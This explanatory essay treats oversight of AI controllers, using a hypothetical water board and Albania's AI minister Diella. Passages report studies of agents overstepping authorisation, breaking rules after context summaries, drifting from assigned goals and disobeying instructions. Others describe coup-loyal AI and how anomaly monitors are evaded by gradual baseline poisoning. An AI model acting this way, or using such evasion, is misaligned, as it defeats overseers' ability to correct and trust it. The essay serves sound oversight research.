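Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own. AKSHI, the national agency for the information society, developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. The government never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, an EFE report in El País. The promise of an incorruptible minister therefore depended on the people at AKSHI.

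Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported on 16 December that AKSHI's director general and deputy director were under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's own tenders, and accused others of using threats and violence to make competing companies withdraw their appeals. Tirana Times notes elsewhere that AKSHI is an office under the prime minister's authority. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a January 2026 *New York Times* article, gives Rama's response as "we have to wait and see".

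In August 2026 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published more of the allegations. They include cash kickbacks hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By then prosecutors had charged the two officials, but nobody had been indicted. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. In mid-November the former director still had to report to prosecutors, according to Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave*. The allegations remain unproven in court.

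According to El País, there was also no sign as of September 2026 that anyone had misused Diella itself, and there may have been little to misuse. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) found that month that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the public procurement agency told BIRN that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Koha mentions a German think tank's December 2025 analysis that credited the AI ministry with more efficient and impartial tender decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with BIRN's findings.

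Albeu reports that prosecutors suspect the two officials of favouring certain companies through unlawful tender criteria. An AI that scored every bid correctly against such criteria would still choose the favoured company, much as the water controller ended the shortage on paper. The AI also would not help a competitor who had been frightened into dropping an appeal.

The plan has since changed. Rama presented a new centralised model of procurement on 17 November 2026 and announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on it alongside Diella, according to Gazeta Shqip's *“Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin*. AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a file on each business so that companies no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that work on the system was only beginning.

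Rama also said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he called this "contrary to what was said at the beginning". Manual checks could expose rigged criteria if losing bidders can complain safely. They do not determine who is responsible for a wrong decision. The opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

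### AI systems openly loyal to one leader

The Albanian prosecutors are investigating people who allegedly influenced public decisions secretly and improperly. A leader might also demand an AI system's obedience openly, in which case the system's loyalty would not be secret. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, call such a system "singularly loyal" and argue that it could help a leader seize power even in an established democracy.

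Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. If AI could do all this work better than people, a leader could replace them with systems that obey only him. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. The leader could even discard the people who helped him take power.

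One of the historical refusals that Davidson and colleagues cite came in October 1973, when US President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office the following year. An AI system whose objective ranked the president's orders first would have dismissed the prosecutor without any resignations to alarm the public.

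Three invented scenarios show how such loyalty might come about:

- An AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity.
- An army under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.
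- A popular president orders AI systems throughout the government to put his directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let him continue.

Nobody in these scenarios has to break into a system. The danger comes from a gap in the robots' objective and from an amendment procedure that lets the president get what he wants. Davidson and colleagues also expect less scrutiny during a war or other emergency, when leaders can most easily justify haste. Even a system that puts the law first may obey an illegal order if someone gives it false information about recent events.

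They propose that developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and into the terms of government contracts. AI systems should follow the law, and those that do AI research should refuse to bypass security or insert secret loyalties. Governments should ensure that:

- state AI does not serve partisan interests
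- the armed forces buy AI systems from several suppliers
- no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

The last limit might have to be low, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene. Davidson and colleagues would also avoid a single centralised AI project unless it were needed to reduce other risks.

Davidson and colleagues published this argument in April 2025, but it concerns systems far more capable than those of the time, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. Even if the argument is right, the rules have a weakness, because each is part of an objective that somebody can amend. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. They reply that no leader acting alone could remove certain safeguards, such as government oversight, and that a leader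 who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never try.

They also hope today's leaders will show restraint, since those leaders don't know who will hold power next. One of their examples is the filibuster, which lets a minority in the US Senate block most bills and has survived even though a simple majority could abolish it. The precedent is mixed, because the Senate removed the filibuster for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

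An open loyalty is at least visible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with it, whereas a secret loyalty also needs technical defences. But scrutiny helps only while those who object can still act. In the third scenario, the president goes ahead even though everyone knows what he is doing.

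### An objective that people can correct but not capture

The water board could make capture impossible by making the objective permanent. But if it had approved the 30-litre line by mistake, it could never correct it, and 20 districts would go short of water for as long as the controller ran. Any procedure that allows a correction also gives an attacker something to capture, so a board that allows corrections has to try to make corrupt amendments much harder to pass than necessary ones.

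Splitting the authority among several people is the most obvious way. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of winning over each of the nine board members, and each would support a necessary correction with a probability of 80%. If they vote independently and an amendment needs k votes, the chance that it passes is

P = Σ C(9, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = 9

where p is the chance that one member votes for it, and C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of nine.

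| Votes required | Corrupt amendment passes | Necessary correction passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 98% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 74% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 13% |

Requiring five votes instead of one stops nearly all corrupt amendments but very few corrections. Requiring all nine adds little protection and blocks most corrections. On these assumptions, the dilemma is much milder than it first appears.

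The calculation assumes that the members are independent. If one person appoints all nine and can dismiss them, an attacker with a 10% chance of controlling that person has about a 10% chance of passing any amendment, however many votes it needs. That is over 100 times the risk in the five-vote row. Having a court, the districts and the regional parliament each choose three members would reduce the risk more than raising the number of votes required.

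If a new objective takes effect only after a notice period, other people have time to object. Suppose that each week there is a 20% chance that someone notices a corrupt change and stops it. A 4-week notice period would then stop 59% of corrupt changes, and a 12-week period would stop 93%. But necessary corrections have to wait just as long, and in a drought a district could lose its harvest during a 12-week wait.

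The board could reduce this problem by allowing an immediate return to the last approved version while still making new versions wait. That rule would have suited Grok in May 2025, when xAI needed only to remove the unauthorised instruction. It wouldn't help if the approved version were itself the mistake, so the board would also need an exception for emergencies, which an attacker would try to exploit. To limit that abuse, emergency changes could expire after four weeks unless the full board voted to renew them.

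Publishing changes takes little effort and doesn't slow corrections down. It also makes delay useful, because people outside the board can only object to changes they have seen. The board would have to publish its definitions as well as its instructions, and outsiders would need a way to confirm that the controller was running the published text. Even then, publication wouldn't reveal behaviour that comes from the weights. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts, but Grok's searches for Musk's views that July did not come from any instruction in the published prompts.

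If the board could choose only one of these measures, split authority would probably protect it best, because it can stop a corrupt change without relying on anyone to notice it. It works best with publication and a short delay, which give outsiders a chance to catch what the voters missed or allowed. But a leader who controls every voter can shorten the delay and ignore the objections. The board would then depend on people who could refuse to cooperate, such as staff who still know how to work the valves by hand. Keeping those staff would reduce the wage savings expected from the controller.

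## Why is slow corruption hard to detect?

Staff who can still work the valves by hand can help only if someone notices that the controller has gone wrong. The board would notice within days if the controller cut off a district, but could take decades to notice if it sent a little more water to the wrong place each year.

Part of the difficulty is statistical, and the mathematics is well established. Experiments on AI systems are less conclusive because they usually last hours. Even with more data, overseers would still have to decide which changes in a controller's behaviour count as corruption, since it should change as it learns.

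### How long a small shift stays hidden

Suppose District 7 receives an average of 1,000 cubic metres of water a day. Weather and demand make the daily figure vary, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of 100. Someone then corrupts the controller so that the average rises to 1,010. Nobody could see the extra 10 in one day's reading, so a monitor has to combine evidence from many days.

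The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, does this. The monitor subtracts the normal level from each reading and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a number x that normally averages 0. To look for a shift that would raise this average to d, it keeps a running score W:

new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + dx − d²/2)

In the example, d is 0.1. A day with 1,100 cubic metres has an x of 1 and adds 0.095 to the score, while a day with 950 has an x of −0.5 and subtracts 0.055. While nothing is wrong, the score falls by d²/2 a day on average and keeps returning to 0. After the shift, it rises by d²/2 a day on average, and the monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

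A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait for a real one. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out that if false alarms didn't matter, the best rule would be to raise the alarm at the very first reading. Designers therefore choose how many false alarms they can tolerate, then look for the shortest delay. If I stands for d²/2, and the score changes continuously instead of in daily steps, the averages are approximately:

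readings between false alarms = (eʰ − h − 1) / I

readings from the shift to the alarm = (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / I

The table shows the delays if the board accepts one false alarm per 10,000 readings, or about one every 27 years with daily readings.

| Size of the shift (d) | Extra water for District 7 | Threshold (h) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 cubic metres a day | 8.52 | 15 days |
| 0.1 | 10 cubic metres a day | 4.01 | 605 days (20 months) |
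| 0.01 | 1 cubic metre a day | 0.86 | 5,640 days (15 years) |

In the bottom row, the alarm sounds after 10,000 days on average if nothing is wrong and after 5,640 if something is, so a board that heard it would have only slightly more reason to suspect the controller.

The delays grow quickly because each reading contains very little evidence of a small shift. According to *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025), the delay for a given threshold is inversely proportional to the divergence, a measure of how much the new readings differ from the old. Here the divergence is d²/2, so a shift one tenth the size provides one hundredth of the evidence per day. The delays in the table grow by less than a hundredfold at each step only because the score also moves more slowly, so the monitor can use a lower threshold without more false alarms.

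Accepting one false alarm per 1,000 days cuts the delay for the shift of 10 cubic metres from 605 days to 243. A better test would not help much, because CUSUM already comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how he showed this in 1971.

More frequent readings can speed up detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that a delay of 60 readings is two months if the readings are daily, but one second if there are 60 a second. But more frequent readings help only if each one adds new information. Demand at 10:01 is much like demand at 10:00, so a gauge that reports every minute doesn't provide 1,440 times as much evidence as one that reports daily. Some measures can't be taken more often. If the board watches yearly harvests and accepts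 one false alarm a century, even a shift of a full standard deviation takes about six years to detect.

In practice the delays would probably be longer. The calculation assumes that the normal level and the size of the shift are known, that the readings are independent and that the shift happens all at once. It also covers only one district. If the board runs the same test on all 100 districts, it will get a false alarm about every 100 days. To get back to one in 10,000 days, it would have to make false alarms 100 times rarer in each test, and the delay for the shift of 10 cubic metres would rise to about four years.

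Even so, the monitor limits the damage. By the average alarm time, District 7 has received an extra 1,500 cubic metres in the top row of the table, 6,050 in the middle row and 5,640 in the bottom row. The largest is about six days' normal supply. Slow corruption is more dangerous when it consists of small shifts in thousands of decisions, or when its effects are hard to reverse. For example, a farmer who sells their land after several dry years won't get it back when the board corrects the allocation.

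### Monitors that learn the change

The calculation also assumes that the baseline, the record of normal behaviour against which a monitor compares new behaviour, never changes. Many monitors recalculate it regularly because normal behaviour changes over time. Suppose the monitor sets a new baseline every January from the previous year's supply, and raises the alarm if District 7 gets over 10% more than its baseline. A controller that increases the district's supply by 5% a year will never set off the alarm, although the supply more than doubles in 15 years. If the monitor had kept the original baseline, it would have raised the alarm in the second year.

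Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this weakness in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using data from Abilene, a computer network with 12 main sites. Their detector learned the usual pattern of traffic from one week's measurements and looked for departures from it in the next. They simulated an attacker who controlled one site and sent extra traffic in advance, so that the detector would learn to treat a later attack as normal.

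With clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. After one week of extra traffic, which raised the volume on the affected links by 10% on average, it missed 24%. When the attacker instead raised the volume by only about 5% a week for three weeks, the detector missed about half of the attacks, because each week's baseline already included part of the change.

These numbers apply to one type of detector on one network, but any monitor that learns from the behaviour it is supposed to check has the same weakness. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* examines this weakness in industrial plant detectors that keep retraining while in service, a setting closer to a water system.

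*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents one defence, based on robust statistics, which give unusual readings less influence on the baseline. This should work well if an attacker can corrupt only a few readings. It would be less useful against a corrupted controller that raises District 7's supply slightly every day, because none of the readings would look unusual.

Never changing the baseline would prevent it from absorbing corruption, but would also cause false alarms when demand changes for legitimate reasons. If District 7's population grows by 1% of its original size each year, the district should receive 100 cubic metres a day more after ten years. A CUSUM test designed to detect a shift of that size would then raise a false alarm about every 15 days. Staff would probably start to ignore the alarms or ask the engineers for a new baseline.

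A board could keep both baselines. The relearned one would detect sudden faults, and the original one would show how far the supply had moved. Whenever the two differed by more than 10%, the board would have to examine the reasons and approve the change before the monitor could accept it. In the example, this would force a review in the second year. The board could also avoid many false alarms by measuring litres per person instead of total supply, if someone other than the controller counted the people.

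### Goal drift in language-model agents

A controller's goal may also shift while it is in service, which researchers call goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that goal drift is harder to catch than ordinary errors because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as managers of a simulated investment fund. Some had to maximise profits, others to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never included an order to switch. The drift score could range from 0, meaning a model invested as it did without this pressure, to 1.

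When the instructions merely stated the goal, the models maximising profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those minimising emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the models more forcefully to pursue only their assigned goal significantly reduced drift in every case.

A harder version of the test required the model to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, put its new money into the right companies in all 240 runs, though in the hardest cases it kept a few shares that it should have sold. Overall, the models drifted more through inaction than through wrong actions. A monitor that checks only a controller's actions could miss a failure to act, such as not opening a valve that needed to be opened.

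Further tests suggested that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier decisions. The distance between the instructions and the latest decision had much less effect. Not all of these results were statistically significant, but if the explanation is right, years of routine decisions could make it harder for a controller to change its behaviour.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30 steps of pressure with newer models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift. But when each model took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and received a full record of GPT-4o mini's decisions, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The effect varied a lot between settings, but a board that replaces a drifting controller should still think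 carefully about how much of the old controller's history to give the new one.

An agent can also lose a rule. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent regularly replaces older text with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a standing rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, and later asked them to break it. Across seven models, no agent broke the rule while the full text was available, but after one round of summarising, they broke it 30% of the time.

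The summaries were probably the cause. One model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary. The effect was largest for rules specific to one organisation, because training had already taught the models to refuse more obviously harmful requests. Developers can largely solve this problem by copying the rules unchanged into every summary. In a smaller test, rules in the system prompt survived without this step. But if the water board issued a new rule in an ordinary message, the controller might stop following it the next day, even though nobody had changed its weights or its system prompt.

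Stored memories can have a similar effect. As *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains, an agent that saves and reuses its experiences can change its behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. The developer's signature on the weights would still be valid, and restoring an earlier version may not undo the change if the memories stay in place. In one experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent got back its original description of itself but kept most of its changed behaviour. Its memories may explain this, but so may the way the researchers measured the change.

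Agents kept to their task well in one of the longest recent tests. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build three-dimensional browser games from scratch. A typical game took 2.6 to 7.9 hours, depending on the system, and around 1,000 calls to the model. A language model reviewed samples of the work from each quarter of a run. For GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, 96% to 100% of the sampled work still served the task.

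On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter. Bai and colleagues call this adaptation rather than drift, because nearly all the work outside the plan still served the goal, usually after someone had approved an addition to the game.

Agents can also deviate quickly. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models tasks with an unauthorised shortcut. In 25,207 runs with no attacker involved, the more capable models overstepped their authority 43% to 61% of the time, mostly by collecting too much data early on. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes another test, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model has some runs in which it breaks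 down suddenly, rather than declining smoothly, and it rarely recovers. A monitor designed only for slow change would be poorly suited to detecting either problem.

How much drift a monitor finds also depends on what it records. In one experiment in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), agents chose whom a company should contact while someone pressed them to reach more people. The agent searched for people outside the permitted group in all 15 runs but contacted such people in only two. A monitor that checked only the messages would have missed the drift in the other 13 runs.

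### What hours can show about decades

A water controller might serve for 30 years, far longer than any experiment. Suppose engineers run 100 copies of it for eight hours each, or 800 hours in total, and see no drift. If drift occurs at random and at a constant rate, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the total time observed, which here is one case every 267 hours. The test therefore can't rule out nearly 1,000 cases in 30 years.

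To show that drift happens less than once in 30 years, engineers would need 90 years of operation without drift. A thousand copies running at once could provide this in 33 days, but only for problems that are as likely on the first day as on the last. None of the copies would have 30 years of stored memories, summaries and amended rules, so engineers would learn little from the test about problems that build up over time.

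A steady drift is even harder to see in a short test. A controller that increased District 7's supply by 1% a year would increase it by less than 0.001% in eight hours, far too little for any of these experiments to measure.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a simulation in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, although no single step looked unusual. The survey gives this figure as a rough order of magnitude, since it depends on how varied the agent's experiences are. A controller that makes one allocation a week would take about 19 years to reach 1,000 interactions, while one that adjusts valves every minute would reach that number in less than a day.

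### Telling drift from learning

Once the engineers detect a real change, they still have to judge whether it is corruption, because some changes are necessary. A controller that never changed would also fail the board by continuing to supply villages after everyone had left.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told programming agents to put speed ahead of repeated security checks, then added comments to the code that argued for security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth of 12 tasks it was disobeying in all ten runs. It drifted much less when the instruction favoured security. Drift like this can be hard to recognise as corruption because many software companies would prefer what the agent did, even though it had clearly departed from its instructions.

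A complete record of how an AI's values changed doesn't always show why they changed. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 25 characters, all played by the same language model, who needed scarce water to survive and could rewrite their own stated values. When a character designed to be ruthless adds a rule that protects others, it may have learned from the shortage, responded to the prompt's invitation to reconsider its values, or returned to the helpfulness that the model's developer trained into it. Ng and colleagues logged every revision but could not tell which explanation was right.

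*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compared groups of agents that started with different values. The gap in scores between the best and worst groups was three times as large when their values were fixed as when the agents could edit them. The agents that edited their values may have discovered what worked, or they may have lost what made their original values different.

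According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a military AI agent should change its priorities when new intelligence arrives but should not start pursuing a mistaken idea of what its commander wants. Testers have no agreed criterion for telling these two changes apart.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman offer a partial answer in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They consider an institution that uses AI systems as capable as people to pursue a fixed set of values for a very long time. Error-correcting storage can keep the text of those values intact, but the systems can still change as they learn. The meaning of the words in a goal depends on a system's other concepts, so the goal may change if those concepts do. They give three signs that a system's values have drifted and a way to check for each.

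In one hypothetical case, the water controller has been in service for ten years when it starts to count water for young orchards as part of District 7's need, although nobody has edited its instructions. Its estimate of that need rises from 10 units a week to 15, and the district's supply rises from 9 units to 13.4. The controller may have learned that farmers are replacing water-intensive crops with trees that will save water later, or ten years of persuasive petitions from District 7 may have changed what it counts as a need.

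The clearest sign of corruption is behaviour that any sensible person would recognise as contradicting the controller's original values. If the controller met 90% of District 7's need and 80% of every other district's, it would plainly be breaking the rule about equal fractions. In the orchard case, however, it still gives every district 89.6% of what it counts as need. There is no obvious contradiction, because the board never defined "need".

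The next sign is that an earlier version of the controller would reject the new reasoning. The board could run a copy from the year the controller entered service and give it a short, accurate summary of that reasoning. If the copy concludes that the present controller has broken a rule that the copy treats as absolute, the values have probably drifted. This test would work well for a firm rule. For example, if the board had ruled that every household must get at least 50 litres per person a day, and the orchards had pushed some below that, the old copy would flag the breach regardless of what the trees might save later.

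Without such a rule, the old copy's verdict depends on the summary it is given. It may object if the summary mentions only that the controller is watering trees that bear no fruit, but agree if the summary adds that the trees will halve the district's water use within ten years. Both summaries could be accurate, so whoever writes the summary has a good deal of influence over the verdict.

The remaining sign is that the controller's judgement depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it hears the arguments. To check this, the board could start 100 copies of the original controller and have 50 read District 7's petitions before the other districts' objections, while the other 50 read the objections first. If 41 of the first group counted the orchards as a need but only 12 of the second group did, the board would have good reason to suspect that the present controller's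 view depends on whose arguments it read first.

This check seems the most useful for the orchards because it works without a definition of need or a perfect summary. But if 45 copies in each group count the orchards, the board learns only that the order makes no difference. All 100 copies may still have relied on the same false petition or share a bias from their training.

The checks also have drawbacks. Forethought warns that AI systems that test another system may also drift, because they see the same information. It suggests that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have both the testers and the tested systems reset. An institution that was very worried about drift could stop its systems from considering troublesome arguments at all, but it would then miss the good ones too, so the water board, for example, would never learn that orchards save water.

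Each of these checks compares the controller's judgement with its original values or with that of other copies. None of them would reveal that District 7 has no orchards, because someone has to go there to find that out.

### When overseers depend on the controller's reports

A board that has just installed a controller can easily send an engineer to check on District 7. It still employs people who know the district and has recent figures from before the controller arrived. If the controller works well for years, field visits start to look like a waste of money, and the board gets more and more of its information about the region from the system it is supposed to oversee.

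This makes errors harder to see because the controller bases both its decisions and its reports on the same estimate. If the estimate wrongly includes the orchards, the controller sends the extra water and then reports that all 100 districts received 89.6% of their need. The board checks the deliveries against the reported needs and finds that they match.

The controller may also influence which places people inspect. Suppose inspectors visit five of the 100 districts each year. If they choose at random, they have a 40% chance of visiting District 7 at least once in ten years. If they choose from the controller's list of the districts most likely to have problems, they may never visit District 7, because the controller has detected no problem there.

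Staff turnover makes slow corruption harder to detect. After 20 years, most of the board members will have joined since the controller took over, and they will never have seen figures from any other source. They may read every report carefully and still not know what an independent engineer would have written. An AI monitor might not help if it learns about the region from the same records. In the experiment by Menon and colleagues, several models that began with a drifted agent's history adopted its drift.

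No experiment has measured this dependence over decades, so the argument is based on how organisations work. The Soviet cotton fraud is a partial precedent, since Moscow depended on figures from people who gained by inflating them.

Centralisation can also remove outside comparisons that help reveal slow corruption. Suppose a neighbouring region has similar weather but runs its own water system. The monitor could then track the difference between District 7's supply and that of a similar district there. If both supplies have a standard deviation of 100 cubic metres and a correlation of 0.95, most of the variation cancels out, and the difference has a standard deviation of 32. The monitor would detect an extra 10 cubic metres a day after 105 days on average, compared with 605 without the comparison. Dry summers would also cause fewer false alarms, because they affect both districts.

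Outside measurements have exposed distorted figures before. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night. He estimated that autocracies overstated their yearly growth by about 35%. He could make this comparison because those governments did not control the satellites.

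If a single controller ran both water regions, corruption could change both supplies together without changing the difference between them. A national government could still compare its results with those of other countries. If the controller were a singleton, there would be no independently run country to compare with, and it would probably control the satellites too.

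## How can a controller's inputs be kept trustworthy?

Every method of protecting a controller's inputs depends on something the attacker does not control, such as a gauge that has not been tampered with, a secret key or an inspector who refuses bribes. Martínez relied on satellites in the same way.

The theorems about gauges are well established but describe simplified systems. Field experiments have tested how well inspectors work, and researchers have tested defences for language models mostly on artificial tasks.

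### Several gauges instead of one

Suppose seven gauges measure the level of one reservoir, and an attacker has altered two of them. The seven gauges read 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 90 and 90. The mean is 61.7, which is not close to any of the readings. The median, or middle reading, is 51.

An attacker who controls a single gauge can move the mean as far as he likes. But if he controls fewer than half of the gauges, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest readings. Seven gauges can therefore tolerate three false ones, and in general 2f + 1 gauges can tolerate f. The attacker can still move the estimate slightly, from 50 to 51 in this case, so the median limits a small, lasting error but doesn't remove it.

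This protection fails if the false readings have a common cause, meaning one fault or attack that affects several supposedly independent parts at once. Suppose one supplier made four of the seven gauges, and a bad software update makes all four read 90. The other three read 49, 50 and 51. The median is then 90, and the three accurate gauges appear to be faulty.

If each of the seven gauges had an independent 5% chance of giving false readings, four or more would do so only about 0.02% of the time. If one supplier made four of them and there is a 5% chance that someone has compromised it, the risk is about 250 times as high. Buying from seven suppliers helps, but their gauges may still contain the same chip or send their readings over the same radio network. The board can't detect these shared parts from the readings, because accurate gauges also agree with each other.

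### Gauges that measure different things

The laws of physics also make it possible to check gauges against one another. In the earlier reservoir example, readings of 80 for inflow, 90 for outflow and +10 for storage showed that at least one was wrong, but not which. The inflow reading of 80 might have been correct, and the outflow or storage reading false.

With a second gauge for the inflow and another for the outflow, the five readings are 80 and 100 for inflow, 90 and 90 for outflow, and +10 for storage. If the attacker controls only one gauge, the 80 must be false, because only the 100 is consistent with the outflow and storage readings.

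*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that a controller can correct for false readings from any q sensors only if every pair of system states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors at some time during the observation period. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, an attacker can falsify half of these so that the readings fit both states equally well.

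The controller can't correct even one false gauge with the original three, because a change in the inflow affects only two readings. With five gauges, every possible change affects at least three readings, so the controller can correct one false gauge.

A controller can never correct for false readings from half or more of its sensors, however long it collects readings. For almost all systems of the type that Fawzi and colleagues studied, it can correct for any number below half, such as three out of seven. The false readings can be any size. A better control method can't get around the limit, because if any method can keep the system stable despite the attack, the readings must contain enough information to recover the system's true state.

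These results assume that the controller knows exactly how the system behaves, that linear equations describe it, and that the readings have no random error. They also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Real reservoirs lose water to leaks and evaporation, so a small attack could still go unnoticed, as on the power grids.

### Computers that have to agree

A board might run its controller on several computers so that no computer can move a valve by itself. This creates a new problem, because a faulty computer can send conflicting information to the others.

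Suppose computer A reads the gauge and sends the figure to B and C. B receives 50 from A, but C reports to B that it received 90. Either C's report is false or A sent them different figures, and B can't tell which. B must use the 50 in case A is working correctly. By the same reasoning, C must use 90 if that is what A sent it. So if A is faulty, B and C act on different water levels, and one may try to open a valve while the other tries to close it.

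Adding a fourth computer, D, solves this. B, C and D share the figures they received from A, and each uses the median of the three. If A sent 50, 50 and 90, all three have the same list and use 50. If A sends the same figure to all three but C misreports it, B and D still each have two correct figures, so the median they use is correct.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved the general rule that agreement despite f faulty participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants. They described the participants as generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Their method takes 9 messages for four participants with one traitor, and 156 for seven with two. It assumes that every message sent arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that participants notice if a message is missing.

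If participants sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, C can no longer invent a message from A. The honest participants can then agree no matter how many traitors there are, but they may agree on something false. For example, if silt has blocked the only gauge, four computers that follow the method perfectly will still use the wrong water level.

### Signatures and records of origin

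Gauges can sign their readings with a secret key so that the controller can detect any changes made in transit. If each signed message includes the time and a sequence number, the controller can also detect missing messages and old readings presented as new. An attacker with access to the line would then have to steal the key or interfere with the gauge itself to falsify a reading.

The controller's commands need signatures too. In 2000 an attacker used radio commands to take over equipment that operated valves in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia. The equipment carried out his commands and, as Fawzi and colleagues recount, a million litres of sewage flooded a hotel's grounds, a park and a river.

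In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). It recommends a signed record of where data came from and what happened to it inside the AI system. Whoever revises the data should sign the new version, and nobody should be able to alter old entries in the record unnoticed. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages owners of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

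Such a record is especially useful after someone discovers a lie. If inspectors find in June that District 7's office has been exaggerating its reports since January, the board can identify and correct every allocation that relied on them.

But a record of origin can't show that a report is true. The guidance makes this point about content credentials, signed labels showing who made or edited a picture or document. A blocked gauge will sign the wrong level every hour, and District 7's office can sign a false report. The signature only makes it harder for the office to deny that it sent the report.

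A list of approved websites offers limited protection because a site can change owners. According to NSA guidance, an attacker can buy expired web addresses that a training dataset links to, sometimes for as little as $60 in total, and replace their contents. The controller could store a hash of each approved page to detect changes, but this wouldn't work for a page of crop prices that should change every week. The NSA also suggests trusting some web material only if it appears on many different sites. Since the Pravda network publishes the same claims on many sites, the controller would have to count independent owners rather than sites.

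The guidance tells operators that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change an attack, which could mislead a board about slow corruption. This may be true of most attackers, who want quick results, but if an attacker raised a reading by 0.1% a week, the change would look exactly like harmless drift.

### Random audits

Since a signed report can be false, someone has to check the facts. The water board can't inspect 100 districts every week, but it may not need to. Suppose a false report gains a district g if nobody checks it, and costs the district L if an inspector does. If the chance of an inspection is p, the average gain from lying is

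(1 − p)g − pL

This is positive only if p is less than g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 9, a district can expect to lose by lying once the board inspects more than 10% of reports, or about ten districts a week. The board should draw lots for the inspections after the reports arrive, so that no district knows when it reports whether it will be inspected. The controller should have no part in the draw.

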